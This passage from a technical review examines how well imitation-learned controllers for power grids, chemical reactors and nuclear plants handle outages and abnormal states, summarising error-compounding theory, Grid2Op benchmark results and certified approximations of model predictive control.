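The length of the run affects the shortfall only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. The older argument bounds the error per step and multiplies it by T to bound the chance of any mistake during a run. Foster and colleagues showed that the logarithmic loss directly bounds the chance of a mistake over the whole run, which saves a factor of T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the rewards to keep R constant, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

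Infrastructure meets some of these conditions. Most controllers use the same parameters at every step, and the logarithmic loss suits choices such as which breaker to open. A software expert usually gives the same answer each time, but dispatchers have different styles, so a log that pools many of them can contain different answers to the same situation. With such varied experts, the number of runs needed can grow with T² in the worst case. It is also doubtful that a network can represent a dispatcher's rule exactly, and if it cannot, the penalty for long runs may return.

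Even if all four conditions hold, the result concerns average performance. With 1,000 recorded days, only 550 candidate controllers, and 95% confidence, the formula allows an average shortfall of about 8% of R. A controller that loses the whole day's reward whenever one of the 121 unrecorded contingencies occurs has an average shortfall of about 6%, so it still satisfies the bound.

### Valves, generators and other continuous settings

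Unlike a breaker, which is either open or closed, a valve can be partly open, for example at 41.3%. No controller trained on a finite log will reproduce such a setting exactly, so if every mismatch counts as an error, its error rate is 100%. Bounds that rely on this error rate are then uninformative.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured the distance between the expert's action and the controller's, and found that errors can grow much faster. They proved this for some stable systems, where disturbances die away without intervention. In these systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic controller grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T over T steps, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, that multiplies a small error by about 130. In some unstable systems, the factor is 2^T for any kind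 of trained controller.

Accurate imitation does not carry over because two different systems can look identical while the expert is in control. In a simplified example, a small deviation x is multiplied at every step by either 1.1 or −1.1. A correction of −1.1x removes the deviation in the first case. In the second, it changes the factor to −2.2, so the deviation more than doubles in size at each step. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which case applies because the expert keeps x at zero.

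Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their stable systems. As training went on, the learned controllers' error on held-out expert data fell but their error in operation rose, and they did worse than random inputs.

That result has exceptions that matter for infrastructure. If engineers have an accurate model of how the system responds, they can restrict training to controllers that keep it stable. Many process plants have a model because model predictive control (MPC) depends on one, but a stuck valve changes the plant's response, and the model may then be wrong. Errors also stay limited if the expert's data are well spread around the normal path. Human logs are likely to lack this spread because operators try to keep the plant on that path. Engineers can get more varied data from a software expert by starting it from thousands of disturbed states.

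Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two practical ways around the problem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The controller can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which helps if the system is stable by itself, or engineers can add noise to some of the expert's runs so that the data include corrections. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, studied rounding each action to one of a fixed set of values. They proved that the rounding error grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the expert's behaviour changes smoothly from one state to the next. Assuming stability is reasonable for a plant in normal operation, but much less so for an overheating reactor.

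### Information the controller does not receive

The theory so far assumes that the learner receives all the information the expert uses. This assumption fails if a dispatcher splits a substation at 15:00 because of the forecast for 18:00, but the log contains only the 15:00 snapshot.

Suppose dispatchers split the substation only when a storm warning arrives, on one day in 200, and the snapshot looks the same with or without the warning. A controller that never splits the substation agrees with them on 99.5% of days. No amount of extra data will improve its choice, because the snapshot doesn't show whether a warning has arrived. DAgger would not help either, because the expert's new labels would still depend on a warning that the controller does not get.

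Information that only the expert can see does less harm if the learner can infer it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a bound on the learner's shortfall that includes a term for this information, and shows that the term disappears if the recorded history contains the same information. On an ordinary afternoon, the learner can probably infer most of a dispatcher's forecast from the time of day and recent demand, but it cannot infer a storm warning from them. Leaving the forecast out of the data can therefore be harmless on ordinary days but cause serious errors on the day of a failure.

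*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the human hears car horns and the learner has only visual data. The driver earns a perfect score of 1, while the learner scores 0.5 however it uses the visual cues. For such cases, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a test of whether a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the recorded data, is enough to make imitation possible. Engineers could use it before training, though they would have to know what their operators respond to.

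The simplest remedy is to record the forecasts, warnings and maintenance plans and give them to the controller. Software experts need the same care because they can also use information the controller lacks. The planner in the Mario experiment had full access to the game's internal state, and a grid optimiser supplied with the simulator's future demand would give answers that no controller could reproduce from present measurements.

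The log will lack some useful behaviour. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert who already has information never demonstrates how to look for it. A dispatcher who hears by telephone that a breaker is faulty avoids using it. A controller that gets no such call would need to check the breaker first, but the log contains no example of anyone doing so.

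## How well do power grid controllers trained by imitation handle outages?

On a small simulated grid that loses a power line twice a day, the best controller built on imitation avoided a blackout on 95% of days, slightly more than the expert programs it had copied. But the simulator only disconnected lines whose loss the expert could usually handle. When a later test included outages missing from one controller's training data, that controller failed about three times as often as one trained on them. The experts in these studies are programs, so the results don't show what a controller could learn from human dispatchers.

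### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, RTE's simulator. At each five-minute step, the controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and Grid2Op computes the new flows. A line's loading is its current as a percentage of its thermal limit. In a typical set-up, a line disconnects if its loading stays above 100% for three steps in a row. The run ends early if a generator or a group of customers loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the simulator cannot find a valid solution.

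Each simulated substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Power flows between equipment on the same busbar but not from one busbar to the other, so moving one end of a line to the second busbar changes the routes that power can take. Before making such a change, called a topology action, a controller can simulate it in Grid2Op with forecasts of demand and generation for the next step.

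RTE launched the L2RPN competitions ("Learning to Run a Power Network") in 2019, and van der Sar and colleagues list six up to 2023. One of the 2020 competitions used a grid with 118 substations and had one track with unplanned outages and another with unfamiliar patterns of generation and demand. According to de Jong and colleagues, four of the top five entries in each track combined machine learning with simulation, and the other used rules and simulation without learning.

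In power grid control competitions, entrants have mainly used imitation as a first stage before reinforcement learning. A controller that learns only by trial and error often ends up doing nothing, because the grid's default connections are usually good enough and better ones are hard to find. Copying an expert first gives it some useful actions to start from. The 2023 winning entry used this approach.

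### Two expert programs on a small grid

De Jong and colleagues tested imitation as a method in its own right on a grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, five generators and 11 points of demand. They split 1,000 simulated four-week scenarios into single days and reset the grid's connections to the default between days. The controller completes a day if the grid can still deliver enough power when the day ends.

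Both of their expert programs do nothing until some line passes 97% loading. The greedy expert then simulates every available action and takes the one that gives the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. The N-1 expert also prepares for the next failure:

1. It simulates every action and keeps those that leave all lines below 100%.
2. For each of these, it removes one line at a time from the simulated grid and notes the highest loading that results.
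3. It takes the action with the mildest worst case. If no action passes step 1, or if every remaining action would lead to an immediate blackout after the loss of some line, it acts like the greedy expert.

With all lines in service, the greedy expert completed 99.7% of days and the N-1 expert completed all days, while a controller that did nothing completed 59.8%. The N-1 expert took 51,716 actions, about twice the greedy expert's 25,843.

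When one line was out for the whole day, the greedy expert's results depended heavily on which line it was. The expert completed 99.7% of days without line 2 and 94.8% without line 6. With any of the low-voltage lines out, except for three, the expert failed on almost every day.

The training data combined the N-1 expert's decisions on the complete grid with the greedy expert's decisions on grids missing one of six lines, chosen because the greedy expert could handle their loss well. The researchers excluded moments when an expert did nothing because no line was loaded above 97%, and they discarded all data from days that ended in failure. This left 196,477 decisions for training and 59,150 from other scenarios for testing.

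### Why the network matched only three-quarters of decisions

A plain neural network with four hidden layers was trained to predict which equipment the expert would move. It chose the expert's exact action in 76.4% of the test cases.

A few actions dominate the data, and the network chose the rare ones even less often than the experts did. This is the averaging problem described earlier, although here the data does include the rare actions. Rarity doesn't explain all of the network's errors, because it matched the expert in only 61.1% of cases where the expert chose the fifth most common action.

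Many of the network's errors came in grid states similar to others in which the expert had acted differently. The researchers paired each of 2,500 cases with the most similar other case. The network was right 93.0% of the time when the expert had taken the same action in both, but only 44.4% of the time when the actions differed. The researchers suspect that the expert was responding to forecasts of demand and generation, which the network did not receive.

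The network can choose a different action from the expert without making a mistake, since several actions may relieve the same line. The researchers had the network run the grid to find out how much its errors mattered.

### Results with unplanned outages

In this test, a program called an opponent caused faults. Twice a day, it disconnected one of the same six lines as in the training data for four hours. The network ran the grid alone or with one of three kinds of support. In the simplest, a simulation checked each proposed action and replaced it with doing nothing if it would overload a line and make the highest loading worse. The other two kept this check and also handed control to an expert whenever a line was above its limit. One used the greedy expert and the other used the N-1 expert.

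| Controller | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |
| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with check | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| Network with check and greedy fallback | 99.85% | 93.76% | 33 ms |
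| Network with check and N-1 fallback | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |

A controller's failure rate without line outages is a poor guide to its failure rate with them. The neural network alone failed on 3.7% of days when every line stayed in service and on 13.7% when lines failed. With the N-1 fallback, the rate rose from about 0.03% to about 4.8%.

The network alone did better than the greedy expert in the outage test. This is less surprising given that a line was out for only eight hours a day. For the other sixteen, the grid was complete, and the network had learned to control a complete grid from the stronger N-1 expert.

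An expert program took over as soon as a line exceeded its limit, so the 95.17% also doesn't measure what the network learned about emergencies. During an outage this program was always the greedy expert, since the N-1 expert works only on a complete grid. The fallback also makes the average decision time misleading. The hybrid is about 50 times faster than the N-1 expert on average because it rarely needs the expert's search, but in an overload it has to wait for the full search. On a larger grid with many more actions to simulate, this wait would be longer, and it would come when there is the least time to decide.

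### What the test left out

The opponent could disconnect only six of the grid's 20 lines, and the training data included long outages of all six. The outages that the greedy expert could not handle appeared in neither the training data nor the test. Even the N-1 expert did not consider them, because it skipped lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to run. The opponent also left at least an hour between outages, so the controllers never had to handle two disconnected lines at once.

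Some of the omitted outages may have no solution in the experiment because the controllers could only switch connections, whereas a real operator could also adjust generation or shed load. If no switching action can save the grid, an expert limited to switching cannot demonstrate the right response.

Leaving out failed days removed more of the difficult cases. With line 6 out, the greedy expert failed on 5.2% of days, and these were presumably among the hardest. Discarding them keeps bad decisions out of the training data, but it also removes any sound decisions made earlier in the day and the states just before a blackout. An alternative would be to keep those states and have a stronger expert label them, which is possible because the experts are programs.

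In the test, the opponent could remove a line at noon, after the controller had already split several substations. This was harder than the situation in the training data, where the line was missing from the start of the day. De Jong and colleagues think this difference may have worsened the drift that occurs with behaviour cloning, and they suggest DAgger as a remedy.

### Did avoiding rare actions help?

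The researchers had not expected the hybrids to outperform the experts, and imitation alone does not explain it. They conjecture that the network benefited from neglecting rare actions. An action that is best in many grid states probably leaves the grid in a robust arrangement, whereas a rare one may suit only the exact state in which the expert chose it. Their 2025 follow-up, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, suggests that discarding the failed days may also have helped by biasing the network towards successful behaviour.

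The network may also have benefited from learning from two experts. Both act greedily while a line is out, but the network may still apply behaviour it learned from the N-1 expert on the complete grid. With line 6 out all day, the network with the greedy fallback completed 97.0% of days, against 94.8% for the greedy expert alone. That result fits all three explanations. Part of the difference may also be chance, because the expert's figure covers all the scenarios and the network's covers only the test scenarios. Retraining the network with extra weight on rare actions, or on the greedy expert's data alone, would help distinguish the explanations, but neither study reports doing this.

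Even if the conjecture is right, it probably applies only to outages that common actions can handle. Outages of the six lines were of this kind, since the greedy expert handled them mostly by repeating a few actions. An unusual failure may need an unusual action, and a network that avoids rare actions would then be at a disadvantage.

### Outages missing from the training data

The 2025 follow-up held back outages of two other lines, 1 and 3, to test how well the controllers generalised. It also compared the plain network with graph neural networks. A plain network receives the grid as one long list of numbers and must learn from examples how the parts interact. A graph network treats each generator, point of demand and line end as a node, passes information along the connections, and applies the same weights everywhere. It can therefore apply what it learns about one part of the grid to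 another, and it represents a missing line by leaving out a connection.

The usual graph links only the two ends of each line and equipment that is currently on the same busbar. It omits links to equipment on the substation's other busbar, although the controller has to decide what to move there. The researchers added these links in an extended version. For reference, they also trained the extended network on outages of lines 1 and 3 only.

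| Network | Accuracy on familiar grids | Accuracy with line 1 or 3 out | Days completed alone, lines 1 and 3 failing | Days completed with N-1 fallback, lines 1 and 3 failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.74% | 94.49% |
| Usual graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.06% | 95.69% |
| Extended graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.02% | 95.41% |
| Extended graph, trained on lines 1 and 3 | – | 80.7% | 92.72% | 98.52% |

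With unfamiliar outages, the plain network's accuracy fell by more than half, but the network still completed almost as many days as it had with familiar ones (83.7% against 86.3%). The follow-up suggests that several actions often work equally well and that a few difficult days produce many of the unusual decisions, so many errors may affect only a few days. The comparison also favors the network because losing line 1 or 3 seems to be less serious. A controller that did nothing completed 54.2% of days with these outages, compared with 46.6% in the original test.

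Comparing the extended graph network with the reference version is more informative, because both faced the same outages but only the reference version had trained on them. Acting alone, the extended network failed on 12.0% of days and the reference version on 7.3%. With the N-1 fallback, which uses simulation, the rates fell to 4.6% and 1.5%, so the extended network failed about three times as often. The reference version did better even though it had less than a quarter as much training data, none of it from the complete grid.

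Graph networks appear to generalise better than plain ones, but not well enough to replace training examples of the outage itself. The evidence comes from outages of two lines on one small grid, and the greedy expert completed 86.3% of days when those lines failed. The test did not include the lines that the expert could hardly manage without.

### Soft labels on a larger grid

In the studies so far, the network learned a single correct action for each state. The greedy expert simulates every action before it picks one, so this approach discards most of the simulation results. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, kept these results and turned them into soft labels, which assign a weight to every action.

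Let ρ_max(s, a) be the highest line loading that the simulator predicts after action a in state s, with 1 meaning 100%. Each action gets an effectiveness score e_a = 1 − ρ_max(s, a), and its label is

Ψ(a | s) = exp(e_a / τ) / Σ_a′ exp(e_a′ / τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions. The temperature τ controls how strongly the labels favour the best action, and the researchers set it to 0.01. Suppose three actions would bring the highest loading to 85%, 86% and 95%. Their labels are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. An ordinary label would treat the 86% action as simply wrong, but with soft labels the network learns that it is nearly as good as the best.

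The test grid had 118 substations, 186 lines and an electricity mix like that expected in 2050. The controllers could choose from 2,030 topology actions. When a line passed 90% loading, they simulated the neural network's suggestions in order until one brought the grid below that level. An N-1 version instead took the ten best suggestions and simulated the loss of single lines under each.

The score in this test is 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing every one-week scenario, with up to 20 more points for low costs and energy losses. The greedy expert scored 37.91, and a graph network trained on its single best actions scored 38.28. Soft labels raised the graph network's score to 43.84. The N-1 version scored 44.43, which Hassouna and colleagues report as a 17% improvement over the expert. Most of that improvement came from the soft labels, and the additional N-1 simulations added only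 0.59 points.

These scores are still far from 80. In the seven-day scenarios, the median survival time was 1,299 steps (about 4.5 days) for the best controller and 1,014 steps (about 3.5 days) for the expert. The simulation includes equipment failures, but the study has no separate results for them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from handling outages better.

The researchers collected no labels when a blackout was imminent and no action could resolve the overload in the next step, although the formula would have worked in those states too. If the best action lowers a line's loading from 118% to 104%, the line is still overloaded, but a second action five minutes later might bring the loading below 100% before the line disconnects. The training data contain no examples of how to begin such a sequence. At run time, the standard version does nothing if none of its actions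 brings the loading below 90%, even if one of them would reduce the overload.

Hassouna and colleagues also found a software problem that limits how controllers can respond to outages. Grid2Op's usual way of specifying a topology action assigns every piece of equipment at a substation to a busbar. If that includes the end of a line that is out of service, the simulator rejects the whole action, so losing a line blocked every such action at the two substations it connects, where a controller is likely to need them. After the researchers corrected this, the score of an earlier reinforcement-learning controller rose from 37.13 to 39.40 without retraining. Some older results may therefore understate what controllers can do after an outage.

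### Results from 2026

The main grid-topology results of 2026 come from reinforcement learning and search, with imitation in a smaller role. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train controllers with ten different graphs of a 14-substation grid. The extended graph from the imitation study completed 93.3% of test episodes, compared with 96.7% for a simple graph with one node per active busbar. A plain network averaged 92.9% but varied much more between training runs. The extended graph's advantage may therefore depend on the training method. The study did not exclude particular outages from training, so it does not test whether graph networks handle unfamiliar outages better.

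In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans by searching through possible moves. Their controller reached a peak survival rate of 98.43%. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs some hand-written rules about the grid to produce a reliable controller.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) uses a newer L2RPN benchmark in which an opponent causes unannounced outages. Its controller compares actions by simulating their consequences, but the simulation leaves out random failures, so the controller can respond to a line that has already failed but chooses its next action as if no other line will fail without warning. The greedy expert on the 14-substation grid also didn't account for future failures, and when lines failed, the share of days it completed was about ten percentage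 points lower than the N-1 expert's.

Imitation can also make a controller easier to inspect. In policy distillation, a simpler model learns to copy a trained controller. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) applies this to power grids because human operators must be able to audit a controller's recommendations. The simpler model would still need examples of how the original controller responds to rare failures.

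### Generators and voltage

Operators more often relieve an overload by changing the output of power stations. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning*, trained a controller to do this on a grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines. The expert was a set of rules that, when a line is at risk of overloading, lowers the output of nearby generators on the sending side, raises it on the receiving side, and then rebalances the whole grid. The controller learned first by behaviour cloning and then by DAgger, with the rules supplying the labels.

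The imitation controller was tested on ten simulated days with one disturbance each. Five of the disturbances were 80-minute line outages, two were generator losses, and three were sudden changes in demand or renewable generation. The larger of the two lost generators supplied 11.3% of total output. The simulated grid stayed solvable on all ten days with the imitation controller, compared with eight for a conventional method and seven for reinforcement learning.

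In a separate case, Xu and colleagues disconnected line 106 at 08:20. Under both the conventional method and reinforcement learning, the loading of line 107 rose to 117% and the line disconnected at 08:40. Two more lines disconnected at 09:00, and by 09:25 fourteen lines were out and the grid had collapsed. The imitation controller had kept loadings lower before the fault. Under its control, line 109 overloaded at 09:15, but the controller removed the overload within five minutes by changing the output of three generators by 5 to 7 megawatts each.

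This example is promising, but it covers only ten days. Even if they were a random sample, ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The study also doesn't report how the expert's rules performed on their own, so we cannot tell whether the network matched them. The network took 0.13 seconds per decision, compared with 2.2 for the conventional method, but the rules were also designed to avoid slow repeated calculations and might be fast enough to use directly.

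In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to control voltage by imitating a software expert on real grid states. They used 10,433 snapshots from the control centre of the grid in Jiangsu, China, covering January to March 2020. The expert was a program that tried random voltage settings in a simulator until one removed every violation of the voltage and line limits. The network learned only from the successful last steps of these searches.

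The network solved 979 of 1,000 test cases with a single action. Random search needed about 12 attempts on average but failed in only 13 cases, so at least eight of the network's 21 failures had a solution. Zhou and colleagues found that the cases random search could not solve lie in a region of the data separate from the ordinary cases. The network had no demonstrations for them, because each demonstration was the successful last step of a random search. The study does not describe any tests with equipment outages. It also split the snapshots into training and test sets at random. There were about 115 snapshots per day, so many test cases were probably close in time to a training case.

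Imitation can also make the start of reinforcement learning safer. *Safe dynamic optimization of automatic generation control via imitation-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to frequency control, which adjusts generators to keep supply and demand in balance. The controller first copied recorded expert decisions so it would not start with random actions that could push the frequency outside its limits. The paper focuses on changes in wind power, so it is not evidence about how the controller handles the loss of lines or generators.

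### A language model that looks up past cases

A language model can imitate earlier decisions without further training if its prompt includes them as examples. In *Large Language Model as An Operator*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to plan the next day's voltage settings on a simulated local grid with 141 nodes. Their system stores ten past cases, each with a forecast, the reasoning, the actions taken and the resulting voltages. It retrieves the two that best match the new forecast and adds them to the prompt for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model.

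Human experts can write the stored cases, but the language model can also produce them, so some of the expert demonstrations may be its own. After each day, the model revises its plan using the actual voltages and tests the revisions in a simulator. If the best revision outperforms a retrieved case, it replaces that case in the store.

Over 30 test days, voltages were outside their limits 0.139% of the time with the model in control, compared with 12.5% with no control. Without the stored cases, the figure was 13.3%, no better than with no control, so nearly all of the model's skill came from having suitable examples rather than from its general knowledge.

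Yang and colleagues did not test equipment faults, and their system would probably handle them poorly. It compares cases only by their forecasts of demand and solar power. If a capacitor failed overnight, the system would still retrieve two sunny days on which the capacitor worked. It also has room for only ten cases, so it could hold very few examples of rare faults.

A different design relies on calculation instead of stored cases, so it does not require a past example of the same fault. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a language-model agent that investigates a failure by running a power-flow solver, tries a repair, and reruns the solver to see whether the repair worked. The paper's test suite has 13 preset scenarios for each grid, and only two of them are in the contingency category.

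## What has imitation achieved in process plants, and what happens in abnormal states?

In process plants, imitation has mostly made an existing controller faster. Researchers have trained neural networks to copy model predictive control (MPC) on simulated chemical reactors, and some of these methods can guarantee that the copy keeps the reactor within its limits. But the guarantee holds only where the MPC can find a safe action and the plant behaves as the controller's model predicts, and a serious fault can break both conditions. There is less evidence on copying human operators during accidents. One study on a nuclear simulator tested its network on a single accident of a type already in the training data.

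### Copying a model predictive controller

In approximate MPC, the software expert is an MPC, and a neural network learns to output the same action without solving an optimisation problem.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, did this for a simulated tank reactor. Its temperature and concentration drift from the desired point unless the controller keeps adjusting the flow of coolant. They laid a fine grid over the possible temperatures and concentrations and solved the MPC problem at each point that had a solution, which gave 1.6 million demonstrations.

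A network that closely matches these demonstrations isn't necessarily safe. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that small errors alone do not generally guarantee that a plant stays stable or within its limits. An MPC often runs a plant at a limit, because that tends to be the cheapest place to operate, and even a slight error there can push the plant past the limit.

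Hertneck and colleagues therefore designed the expert to tolerate the network's errors:

1. Choose η, the largest allowed difference between the network's action and the MPC's.
2. Design the MPC so that the plant stays within its limits even if every action is off by up to η. To do this, the MPC plans with tighter limits than the real ones.
3. Solve this MPC at many states and train the network on the answers.
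4. Check that the network stays within η of the MPC.

If the check succeeds, the network's action always differs from the expert's by an error the expert can tolerate, so the MPC's stability proof also covers the network. Small errors can't compound in the way described earlier, because the MPC's safety margin absorbs them at every step.

### Checking the error

Hertneck and colleagues checked the network statistically. They simulated p runs from random starting states and counted a run as a success if the network stayed within η throughout. If μ is the true success rate and m the observed one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they differ by h or more:

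P(|m − μ| ≥ h) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ph²)

With 34,980 runs and 99% confidence, h is about 0.0087. The network succeeded in 99.87% of runs, so the true success rate is at least 99%. This figure is conservative, because a network that strays beyond η may still keep the reactor within its limits. But it is an average over starting states. The roughly 45 failed runs could all have started in the same corner of the grid, in which case the network might fail every time a fault pushes the reactor there.

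Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, instead derived a limit on the error in each individual state. Suppose the nearest training sample is a distance δ away. Between that sample and the current state, the MPC's action can change by at most L_MPC · δ, where L_MPC is the steepest rate at which it varies. The network's action can change by at most L_NN · δ. At the sample itself, the two differ by at most ε_D. Adding these gives

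error ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) · δ + ε_D

To keep the error below a chosen ε, the samples must be dense enough that every state has one within

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

Alsmeier and colleagues applied this to a simulated reactor with four concentrations, where the controller sets the strength of one ingredient's feed. They allowed an error of 0.05 in the feed and 0.01 at the samples, with rates of 3.15 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network. The formula gives a distance of 0.006, and covering the reactor's safe operating region at that density took 6,417,883 samples.

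| | Two-state reactor (2018) | Four-state reactor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Allowed error, as a share of the input's range | 0.26% | 10% |
| Mean time per decision, MPC | 710 ms | 20.7 ms |
| Mean time per decision, network | 3 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Time between decisions | 100 ms | 30 s |

In 100 simulated runs of the four-state reactor, neither the network nor the MPC broke a limit. The network's largest error was 0.0009, far below the 0.05 allowed.

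The certificate may not hold everywhere, for two reasons. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the MPC's steepest rate of change from 10,000 states, and the rate could be higher somewhere between them. The derivation also fails if the MPC switches to a different set of active limits between the sample and the current state, which they acknowledge a dense grid does not rule out. Statistical checks also remain in use. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a network and testing it until it meets the error limit with high probability.

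Dense sampling becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With the same spacing, adding a fifth concentration would raise the number of samples to more than 400 million, and a real distillation column has many more than five variables. An earlier paper from the same group, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025), reduced the density needed on a simulated pendulum by also using how the best action shifts when the state changes slightly.

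### Where the guarantee ends

To tolerate errors, the MPC has to operate more conservatively. In the four-state reactor, each concentration may range from 0.05 to 0.45. The network's error and outside disturbances can together move the state by up to 0.0035 in one step, and the effect can grow by 11% with each further step. The MPC must therefore keep the concentrations it plans for nine steps ahead about 0.05 away from both limits, and these two margins together take up a quarter of the range.

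Partly for this reason, the MPC's guarantee could not cover every state within the reactor's limits. Alsmeier and colleagues tried 194,481 evenly spaced states and kept 60,626, or 31%, as the region where the MPC has a solution and will continue to have one. They drew all the training samples from this region. If a fault pushes the reactor out of it, the network still outputs a feed setting, but no one knows whether that setting is safe. Engineers could loosen the MPC's limits so that it finds solutions outside the region, and train on those too, but the guarantee would not cover them.

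The guarantee can also fail inside the region if the plant no longer matches the model. Suppose the feed valve sticks at 1.25 when the network's command is 1.40. The 0.15 difference is three times the allowed error, even if the network has copied the MPC perfectly. A drop of roughly 10% in the strength of the other feed, which the model treats as fixed, would also be enough to reach the allowed error.

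An MPC that runs online has the same problem at first, but it can replan once engineers enter the fault into its model. Engineers would have to retrain the network instead. This is feasible for a known fault, since solving the MPC 6.4 million times at 20.7 milliseconds per sample takes about 37 hours on one processor core. But they would have to do this for every fault at every severity, and the plant would need to identify the fault reliably before switching to the right network.

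### Is the speed needed?

The network's speed makes little practical difference for the four-state reactor. That reactor needs a decision every 30 seconds, and the slowest MPC solution took 86 milliseconds. Speed does matter for the two-state reactor, where MPC needed 0.71 seconds for a decision due every 0.1 seconds.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, finds only a few hardware applications of approximate MPC despite a great deal of theory. Its examples come from power electronics, robotics and control units for cars, and none is a process plant. One reason may be that many process plants change slowly enough for an optimiser to keep up. MPC itself is common in industry, but the plants that use it run an optimiser, so their safety record is not evidence about networks that imitate one.

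### What a plant's own history contains

Plants also have long records of real operation, and *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (2024) suggests using behaviour cloning on these records to give a reinforcement-learning controller a safer starting point. The controller would then continue to learn in a simulator and on the plant.

Much of this history comes from steady operation, when simple feedback loops make most of the adjustments. A network trained on it would have little variation to learn from and would mainly copy those loops, which the plant already has.

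Start-ups and shutdowns take the plant through a much wider range of states, but they are infrequent. If a plant starts up twice a year and each start-up takes two days, start-ups make up about 1% of the record, and ten years of data contain only 20 of them. Both are planned, and operators usually follow a written procedure, so an engineer can tell what each action was for. In *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, Kim, Bae and Lee (2023) report that nuclear plant start-up and shutdown are still manual, but they trained their start-up controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator instead of by imitating operators.

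Fault recovery is harder to learn from historical data than either. Faults are unplanned, the right response depends on what has broken, and the recorded response may be a poor one. Volunteers often responded poorly to the hardest fault in the formaldehyde simulator.

### Copying operators through simulated accidents

Lee and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous Algorithm for Safety Function State of Nuclear Power Plant*, collected demonstrations of accidents on a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. Automatic systems and a human operator together handled 206 accident scenarios:

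| Simulated accident | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of coolant through a leak | 60 |
| Loss of coolant, with failed safety injection | 60 |
| Failed safety valve on the pressuriser | 10 |
| Failed safety valve, with failed safety injection | 10 |
| Ruptured steam generator tube | 18 |
| Ruptured tube, with failed safety injection valve | 18 |
| Broken main steam line | 30 |

Safety injection pumps emergency water into the reactor, so 88 of the scenarios combine an accident with the failure of a system meant to contain it. A real plant's log is very unlikely to contain even one such combination. The 206 scenarios last about half an hour each, which adds up to roughly 100 hours of operation. Lee and Kim do not say who the operators were or how many there were, so it is unclear whether the demonstrations came from licensed reactor staff.

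The network was an LSTM, a type that can retain information from earlier inputs. It received ten seconds of data at a time, covering 74 physical measurements and the states of 94 components, and output 94 control signals for pumps, valves and other equipment. Its average error was about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the network's input included what each component was already doing, this low error may partly reflect the copycat problem described earlier.

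Lee and Kim therefore also let the network run the simulator, which is a much better test. They simulated a leak in the second cooling loop that was not among the training scenarios. The network stopped a coolant pump earlier than the operator and automatic systems had, and sprayed more water into the pressuriser. The water level in the core stayed higher and the reactor cooled faster. Lee and Kim count both as improvements, although operators normally limit the rate of cooling because rapid cooling stresses the reactor vessel.

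The result shows that the network did more than repeat the last state, but it comes from one accident, and the training data contained 120 other losses of coolant. Lee and Kim did not hold out any accident type. They could have set a more demanding test by training the network without the 30 broken steam lines and then testing it on those. A broken steam line cools the reactor too much, so a network that had learned to cool quickly would make matters worse.

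Studying imitation in accidents also makes it look easier than it would be in everyday faults. Kim and Kim (2026) explain in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions* that the accidents a reactor is designed to withstand have well-defined responses. Lesser abnormal states often result from unexpected combinations of faults, and the written procedures may not lead to one clear response. Of the 183 unplanned reactor shutdowns in South Korea since 2000, 157 began with an abnormal situation. An operator at a large plant may need to choose among more than 80 procedures for such situations, and a controller cloned from the operator's actions will learn any wrong choices.

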